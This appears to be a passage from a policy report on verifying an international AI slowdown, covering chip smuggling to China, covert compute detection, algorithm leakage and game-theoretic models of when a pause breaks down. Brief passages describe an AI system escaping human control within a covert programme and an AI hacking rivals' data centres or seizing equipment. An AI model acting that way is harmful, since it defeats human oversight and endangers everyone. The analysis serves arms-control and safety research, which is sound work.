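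Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, made two estimates of how much had been smuggled. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

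The second estimate started from the market inside China. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. They averaged the simulations from both methods to get the figure of 660,000.

At that level, smuggling would have supplied about a third of China's total compute, and at the upper end of the range, more than half. Some of this compute could serve a hidden AI programme.

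These estimates depend heavily on a few guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted compute, a figure based partly on research on tax evasion. It allows for anything from 10% to 80%, and the estimated total would be eight times larger at 10% than at 80%.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or elsewhere.

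The two studies agree fairly well about 2024, for which Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips. But Epoch AI's resale method builds on CNAS's work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the difference in the totals comes from 2025, when smugglers seem to have handled more chips and more powerful ones.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, was more cautious and listed only cases it could find in records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At typical prices, that is only several hundred chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. The findings don't establish which of the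 larger estimates is more accurate, but they show that restricted chips reached Chinese institutions through ordinary purchasing contracts.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing time from a data centre in Malaysia. American rules generally allowed this until recently, so Epoch AI's estimates leave out rented chips.

In November 2026, the American government began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the requirement to any data centre that gives a significant amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, equivalent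 to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The US government also now requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or cut off their supply of chips. Washington is therefore threatening governments that never joined a supplier agreement. Some have reason to cooperate anyway. Malaysia told reporters that it would not let itself "be used to get around export controls", according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Both Malaysia and Singapore have investigated the movement of chips through their territory.

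Buyers might also adapt to the new rule by renting smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected providers, since the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute thought that if a sensitive job could run on ten separate clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold ten times lower. Regulators would then have to monitor many more researchers and start-ups with no connection to China. If renting becomes harder, demand for smuggled chips may rise.

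Even a government that wants strict controls can be slow to enforce them. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had acted too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reports. If so, the department put off enforcing controls aimed at China to protect a trade truce with China.

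### China's own export controls

China is now a supplier as well as a buyer. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence and critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), a size that several Chinese models already exceed. The list also covers some designs for AI chips (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

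China's draft rules on AI exports leave large gaps. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that developers have already published would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November, and exporters must register some transfers while they wait for the final rules.

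The commerce ministry gave the misuse of AI as one reason, including the use of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. American officials have similar fears, and the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. But each country draws up its own list of restricted exports, so a buyer refused by one can try the other. Neither can take back a model once its developer has put it online for anyone to download.

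## How large a lead could a secret AI programme gain, and for how long?

If the United States and China agreed to slow the development of advanced AI and one of them secretly carried on, its gain would depend on how far it got before the other found out and restarted its own work. As far as anyone knows, no government has tried this, so estimates of the lead rest on what AI development requires, how much of it outsiders could see, and a good deal of judgement.

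### Chips, power, people and methods

AI companies train models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, it took about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and a single leading model might need millions by 2030.

A treaty could ban training runs above a certain number of calculations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for AI agreements. Four of the proposals set such a limit, between 10^24 and 10^27 calculations. The table shows how long hidden H100 chips would take to reach three limits in that range if they worked together at 40% of their top speed.

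| Hidden chips | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 8 weeks |

A strict limit asks much more of the inspectors, because a fairly small site can break it within weeks.

The chips also need electricity. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so 500,000 would need around 650 MW, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. But the computing that chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, after four years the same computing would need only about 100 MW, and electricity use would be a weaker clue to a secret programme.

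The programme would also need researchers and engineers, who could reveal it, and good algorithms, meaning the methods and code for training a model. Algorithms leave almost no physical trace. A state can develop them itself, read about them or steal them, and a copy fits on a small drive.

### What satellites and sales records can show

Satellite pictures are good for checking data centres that analysts already know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, although a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the permits covered 15.

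Analysts can also roughly estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. For Colossus, this method gives 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. Pictures do not show the chips or what they are being used for, and the Federation of American Scientists considers pictures poorly suited to finding an unknown data centre.

Larger data centres are harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW, because few other buildings of their size have the cooling equipment they need. Much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, though four is a very small sample. Intelligence agencies can probably detect more than public researchers can.

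Electricity records can likewise show inspectors where a large load is, but not what it is used for. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. This range is for a single site, so a state's hidden total could be larger.

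Researchers can also estimate how large a hidden cluster could be by tracing chips through sales records instead of looking for buildings. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very firm, because knowing who bought a chip does not establish where it is, as Megaspeed's missing chips showed.

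New chips are easier to track than old ones because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory these chips use. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, a covert programme would have to rely mostly on chips stockpiled beforehand. It could not easily replace those that failed, and its stock would fall further behind as legal data centres bought newer chips.

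### The people who know

A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a secret AI programme might be exposed the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among its six main ways to verify an agreement. States could use all three now, whereas most of the technical methods still need research. But nobody can say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

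Suppose each person who understands the whole programme has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one reveals it is 39% in a year and 92% over five years. With 50 people, it is 5% in a year and 22% over five years. A programme that lets AI systems do more of its research needs fewer people, so progress in AI may gradually make leaks, the best source of evidence about secret projects, less likely.

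Research is harder to check than computing, because a new idea may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including a group aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, since no government has yet tried to enforce such limits.

### How much compute could a state hide?

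The most specific public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group estimated how much compute China could divert if it began a year before the deal and both its diversion and American enforcement were competent.

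It estimated with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was around 0.5%, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The group thinks a secret American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely.

One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with much less, about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, inside the estimated range but below its middle. The 1.5 million figure also makes no allowance for the chance that someone detects the project. A smaller project would be harder to notice, which may be why the branch uses a third as much. (If 1.5 million is 0.5% of the world's compute, the total must be about 300 million, so the two comparisons probably refer to different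 dates.)

The comparison with 200 million is meant to explain why the covert project progresses slowly. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the legal projects together have 200 times as much research compute as the covert one.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that he thinks a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But if the total is 200 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% would be 2 million, four times what the covert project in the branch has. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips already smuggled to China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is also larger than that project, though most of those chips probably do ordinary commercial work.

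Another of the plan's authors is more worried than Kokotajlo seems to be, and estimates a roughly 20% chance that, in the deal's first ten years, a covert project will either overtake the legal ones or be on course to do so and force other governments to react. The estimate allows for the possibility that nobody tries, so if there were an even chance of a serious attempt, about 40% of attempts would get that far. With the payoffs used throughout, and counting both outcomes as success, a state would do better by cheating at those odds if it valued a breakout at more than 4.75, compared with 2.5 for complying.

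These figures are all estimates, and members of the group disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario. The range for diverted compute is probably the most useful, since researchers can check it against chip sales and known smuggling. The 20% figure also depends on several guesses about politics and the speed of research.

### When the algorithms leak

A covert project with 0.25% of the world's compute could still gain a lead over legal projects because it ignores the agreement's limits. The legal projects may have 200 times as much research compute and still advance slowly because they comply with those limits. The covert project only has to advance faster than they do, and it can copy part of what they learn.

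How much it can copy depends on how openly the legal projects work. Secrecy about methods is fairly new in the industry: *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recalls that as recently as 2020, OpenAI published detailed information on how it trained GPT-3. One of Plan A's authors estimated the leakage under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available to the public |
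|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish almost all code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors see everything and publish agreed reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors and researchers work almost cut off from outside | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who steals them gets the benefit of the compute that went into it. The author assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more training compute. In the first row, half of 67% plus half of 10% gives 38%. (The published table labels the first column as the share of progress defended, but its totals only work if it is the share leaked.)

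Closing the laboratories would therefore cut leakage by more than four-fifths, but outsiders would learn nothing useful about whether the models were safe. Plan A tries to avoid this trade-off by letting compute grow and holding back algorithms, because guards can monitor chips more easily than ideas.

Leakage alone does not put a covert project ahead. If the two sides start level and 38% of legal progress leaks to the covert project, it must make progress equal to the other 62% on its own just to keep up. Whether it can depends on how much scarce compute slows research, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

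The table below shows results under three assumptions. In each, the covert project has 1/200 of the legal projects' research compute, and the deal holds the legal projects to 10% of the pace they would reach without limits. That is roughly the slowdown needed to spread one year of progress over ten. All figures are percentages of the legal projects' pace without limits.

| If research speed varies with | Covert project's own pace | Total pace, 38% leaked | Total pace, 24% leaked | Total pace, 7% leaked |
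|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| The square root of compute | 7.1% | 10.9% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| The fourth root of compute | 26.6% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 27.3% |

If research speed is proportional to compute, the covert project falls further behind every year at any level of leakage. If speed is proportional to the square root of compute, the project overtakes the legal projects only at the highest level of leakage, and very slowly. After ten years its lead would be worth about one month of unlimited progress. If speed is proportional to the fourth root of compute, the project pulls ahead under all three arrangements, and after five years it would lead by about a year of unlimited progress.

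So the share of compute that a state can hide matters less than how well its researchers can do without compute. The table also assumes that a small project can use every leaked advance, which favours the covert project, because some methods only help projects that have enough compute for very large training runs.

A single discovery could invalidate all of these figures. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader argued that researchers who are free to publish will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on giant data centres would offer no protection. The reader wanted security clearances for AI researchers and penalties for spreading what they learn. Another participant replied that if only the US and Chinese governments had such a method, each could use it without the other knowing. Keeping the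 discovery from the public would stop small groups from using it, but the two governments would have as much reason to cheat as before and much less chance of catching each other.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The case for a decisive lead starts with AI systems that do AI research. Suppose a secret programme is three months ahead, and AI then makes research ten times faster. In those three months the programme makes as much progress as it would previously have made in two and a half years. A rival on the same path reaches the same point three months later. Faster research makes the lead larger without making it last longer, unless the leader uses those months to stop its rival from catching up.

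AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds evidence of progress towards automated AI research, but says it is unclear how much this speeds up improvements in the models. A covert programme would also have trouble taking full advantage of automated research, because it would have to split a small hidden stock of chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments.

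Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, estimated in May 2025 that Chinese generative models trailed American ones by about three to six months, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. This lead has not let the United States dictate terms to China, but that is weak evidence about what a similar lead would allow in future, because AI did much less of the research when the gap opened. The gap between public models may also differ from the real one, since the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

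People who doubt that a short lead could be decisive argue that turning knowledge into power takes a long time. A state that wants an army of drones must still build factories, which its rivals can see and bomb. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI, reports that many of the senior national security figures interviewed considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

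The same paper illustrates what worries the other side with nuclear missile submarines, which deter attack because they are so hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the science would advance by a century by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment.

A state would still have to build the new sensors and put them in the sea, which a secret programme could not do in three months. The example is a better reason to fear leads that last for years. At ten times the normal pace, a three-year lead would allow thirty years' worth of research and leave time to build at least some of the resulting equipment.

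An AI that is very good at breaking into computers could act much faster, because it needs no new factory. It might disable a rival's data centres or weapons before the rival caught up. A covert AI might also seize equipment that others had built legally. Some critics therefore think Plan A, which would fill the world with data centres and robots, would be more exposed to a secret project than an agreement that dismantled most of the chip industry. On the other hand, 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of chips, but perhaps a large one in a world that had scrapped the rest.

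The two sides are in effect disagreeing about T, the payoff from a successful breakout. If a lead brings only a modest advantage, T may be close to the 3.2 used earlier, and a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. If it brings lasting control over a rival, T could be 20, and deterrence requires a 92% chance. Satellites and sales records might well provide a 32% chance of detecting a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents in time, but a 92% chance is much less plausible.

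States may also want superintelligence less than these calculations assume. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task). If so, an expensive secret race for superintelligence would not fit their aims. But Chan was describing public policy, which could change after an agreement made a secret lead more valuable.

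Fear of AI should also discourage some cheating, since governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement might be afraid to break it. But a government can believe that AI is dangerous in a rival's hands and still trust its own scientists to be careful.

### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

If a secret programme is discovered and both states start to race, their caution depends partly on what each knows about the other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, which goes well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

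The first state's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, luck decides the winner. When m is very large, a state that performs even slightly better than its rival almost always wins.

In this example, m = 4 and each state considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know that one is ahead by 0.94, the leader can choose full safety and still win 75% of the time. The weaker state cuts its safety to 0.33, but it wins only a quarter of the time, so the chance of disaster falls to 17%.

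The weaker state's behaviour fits the finding of a laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A state that discovers its covert programme is behind may therefore act more recklessly, even if the race as a whole becomes safer.

Information about a rival can thus make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which both states' capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own. They find that public knowledge is safer except in highly decisive races, where secrecy is safer.

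Suppose, as an extreme case, that the better performer always wins and that each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The chance of disaster is then 42% when capabilities are public and 33% when they are private. When capabilities are public, a leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead of its rival, which in a close race means nearly all of it. A leader with a very large advantage can keep full safety, but a still larger advantage cannot make it any safer, so the easy races do not make up for the close ones. When capabilities are private, neither state can tell that a race is close, and each does best to choose a safety level equal to half its own capability.

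This is a problem for people who think a small lead in AI would be decisive. They have the strongest reason to want secret programmes found, but if they are right, learning that a rival is almost level would also do the most harm. That does not mean states should monitor less, because the model starts with a race already under way, whereas monitoring under an agreement may prevent one.

Secrecy can also lead a state to race against a rival that is not really competing. The United States built the first atomic bomb partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail.

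In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the loser's can too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows. That version probably fits a covert AI programme better, because the programme's system could escape human control while still well behind the best legal ones, and nobody outside the programme could check it.

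## Does a pause on AI become easier to break with time?

A pause on AI would have to last for years, and a secret programme could become more dangerous during that time even if both sides had kept every rule. Gan models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their most advanced AI but continue safety research and keep building data centres. The new chips are legal, but they would speed up a later violation. These chips are latent capacity, meaning permitted equipment, material or knowledge that brings a state closer to breakout, as Iran's stock of enriched uranium did.

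### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind takes twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, twice as long as the leader took to make the same progress. The follower is slower because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. Chinese companies, for instance, train their models on the output of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn.

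In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, each month. Copying closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the follower draws level after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a

At the moment the leader stops, copying contributes u times as much to the follower's progress as the follower's own research does. The higher u is, the more the follower slows down as the gap closes, and the longer it takes to catch up relative to its original lag. The catch-up time divided by the original lag is (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

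A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up if the ratio is 2, which makes u about 3.9 and δ about 13% a month. Copying then supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress. The follower closes 41% of the original gap in the first three months but only 12% in the last three. A follower that started at the same speed without copying would catch up in six months.

The six and twelve months are judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months and thinks China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a lag of eight months instead of six, the same twelve-month catch-up would mean that copying supplies only 58% of the follower's progress. With four months, it would supply 94%. (In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI improves. The follower closes 10.6% of the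 gap a month there, and copying supplies 81% of its initial progress.)

So the leader could pause alone for about a year without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% if both countries race to 29% if the leader pauses for a year and uses the time for safety research. Other ways of slowing down alone can backfire. A rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk reached a ceiling raised the global risk to 97%, because the follower nearly caught up just when AI was most capable and most dangerous.

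A one-year slowdown may also be too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. A mutual pause can last longer because neither side gains on the other. In the simulations, a mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three.

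Those low figures assume that the danger ends once one country finishes developing its AI safely, for example because that country can then protect the world from the other's AI. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it is finished too, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%.

### Chips accumulate while the models stand still

During a mutual pause, the follower stays as far behind in capability as it was at the start. But Gan assumes that each side's compute doubles every six months and that research speed varies with the square root of compute. Each side could therefore do research twice as fast after one year, and four times as fast after two.

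If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. Research is four times as fast after two years, but the catch-up time falls only by about half because extra chips don't help the follower copy any faster.

In the main example, the leader can restart its own programme immediately, so its response window equals the follower's catch-up time. With the payoffs used throughout, the leader deters cheating if its monitoring would produce an average of at least 0.383 findings within that window. As the window shrinks, monitoring must produce findings more often to meet that threshold.

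Gan also deducts 27 from each state's payoff for a monitoring system that would produce one finding a month, and proportionally less for a slower system.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters | Cost to each state | Payoff from complying, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
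| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Complying is worth 2.5 to each state before monitoring costs, and an open race is worth 1.0, so neither state will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Spending that much produces one finding every 18 months on average, which deters cheating only if the follower needs at least 0.383 × 18, or 6.9, months to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the states could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the agreement.

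A fixed deadline for inspectors can fail even sooner. If a treaty required them to find any violation within ten months, then at the start of the pause they would find it before the follower could overtake the leader. A year later, the follower could overtake the leader in less than nine months, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still be too late. A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' models would have no warning, because the gap would not have changed.

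### What moves the date

Cheaper monitoring and a faster response both make the agreement last longer. The table shows the last month of a planned 36-month pause in which the two states would choose to cooperate.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
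| Double | Never | Never | Never |

(In the first entry, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. By then so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.)

At the cost assumed in the example, each extra month the leader would need to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. Growth in compute matters about as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date would be month 10.9. By contrast, the date moves only to month 19.1 if AI at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts.

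The more similar two rivals are, the less time they have to respond to each other. A follower that learns less from the leader must do more of its own research to keep pace, and that research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. If copying supplied 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, then at the start of the agreement it would need 7.6 months to catch up, and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the two states would never reach an agreement at the example's monitoring cost, though they could at half that cost.

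When both countries have the same capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. The time available to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a cheater needs a lead equal to the first twelve months of full-speed development, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If it needs eighteen months' worth, the agreement can last until month 22.8. If six months' worth is enough, the agreement cannot start.

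The follower also has less reason to comply if it expects to do badly in an open race. Gan assumes the two countries would otherwise share control equally. If the leader could expect 55% instead, the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

The two states can also make the agreement last longer by agreeing on safety research. In the main example, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's pace and inspectors can check that it does, the chance of catastrophe over a three-year mutual pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6% in the simulations, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, which lowers it to 6.8% and raises the payoff for complying from 2.5 to 2.6.

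That small rise makes cheating less tempting and makes the states willing to pay more for monitoring. They can therefore cooperate with a window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before if the increase were less than 27%.

### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

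The payoffs used so far are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, half the 80% in Gan's simulations. The higher risk could make an agreement easier to keep, because both sides would have more to lose. With the simulated risks, a three-year pause is worth 0.977 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.7 to each state, and a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2.

But the leader has to decide what to do if it catches the follower cheating. The follower is tempted to cheat only if it thinks advancing alone carries less than about a 29% risk of catastrophe. If the follower is right, the leader's payoff is at least 0.5 from staying paused and −0.2 from restarting. The leader would rather let the follower gain control than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower knows this and has no reason to fear discovery, so monitoring will not deter it.

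Safety research during the pause gradually solves this problem by making a later race less dangerous. In the model, a year of this research cuts the risk from a given AI system by almost two-thirds. After 6.1 months, the risk from a race is low enough that the leader would restart development if it caught the follower cheating. By then the response window is already shrinking, and at the example's monitoring cost the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The two governments would need another reason to comply for the first six months, such as a penalty that hurts the cheater without starting a race.

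If one country developing AI at full speed carried a 25% risk, instead of the 75% in the main simulations, an open race would carry about 28%. The leader's threat to restart would then be believable from the first day, but the agreement would prevent less harm, so both states would be willing to pay less to monitor it. The agreement would last about three days at the example's monitoring cost and 5.3 months at half that cost.

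### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring to illustrate the problem, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that the response window shrinks is more reliable. It holds whenever both sides' AI stays at the same level and research speeds up as chips accumulate, and it appears in every variation of the model that starts with a window.

The model also counts only the money and staff that monitoring requires. Coe and Vaynman saw a more serious problem, which is that inspectors learn things that would help in an attack. The states in the example need about twice as much monitoring after two years as at the start, and a state that can pay for the extra inspections may still refuse them for this reason. The agreement could then fail well before monitoring became too expensive.

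It is also unclear how much the follower gains by overtaking a leader that has stopped. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader keeps to the pause for the full three years. The follower passes the leader after twelve months, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. When the leader restarts on schedule, it retakes the lead and is still first to build AI that surpasses human experts, in month 39.6.

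The follower therefore gains from breaking out only if it can use a temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres. If the only gain comes from finishing first, the leader is the more dangerous cheater. Gan mostly leaves this case aside by assuming that the follower always has twelve months to respond if the leader cheats. If that response time also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

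The model may also be too pessimistic because it treats each review of the agreement separately. Governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it.

### Freeze the chips or the software?

Gan assumes that compute will keep growing, but the two states could also agree to stop that growth. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows.

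Tom Davidson objects to this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). The plan's growth rates imply that the world's compute would increase about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes a takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. A takeoff would therefore be 25 times faster (5 × 5) than without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

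Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A cheater could start using all the forbidden ones at once. Davidson fears that a government would be tempted to do this first if it thought its rival might.

These speed-ups are probably too high. Gan's square-root assumption gives lower figures, about 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times in 2040. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also pointed out that some research takes time regardless of compute, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. If such waiting takes up a tenth of a year-long takeoff, more chips cannot shorten the takeoff to less than five weeks. But even five weeks is very short for governments. The United States took nearly three years to respond in earnest to the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

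Under the same growth rates, the model's dates are less worrying for Plan A, because compute would grow more slowly in the plan's later years. During the plan's full pause, from 2035 to 2040, compute would double about every eighteen months instead of every six. With the other inputs unchanged and the same twelve-month catch-up time at the start, the agreement would last roughly four years.

However, Plan A would also bring the two countries closer together in compute. Davidson reports that the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would then have more than half as much compute as the United States, up from a tenth. By Gan's formula for similar rivals, a follower six months behind with that share of the leader's compute would catch up in at most 5.7 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the example's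 monitoring cost.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a long international pause can build up unused compute and lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement ends. Its main safeguard is an agreement that lets each side destroy the other's data centres. It still prefers to let compute grow because chips are easier to guard than algorithms. More compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as building very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in numbers people can't follow.

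Growth in legal compute also makes hidden chips less important. A hidden stock equal to 0.25% of the world's compute when the deal began would be 0.0025% after legal compute had grown 100-fold. If the world stopped making chips, the hidden share would stay at about 0.25%. But growth in legal compute protects only against a cheater that relies on hidden chips. A state that seized its own declared data centres and ignored the inspectors would have more computing power the later it did so.

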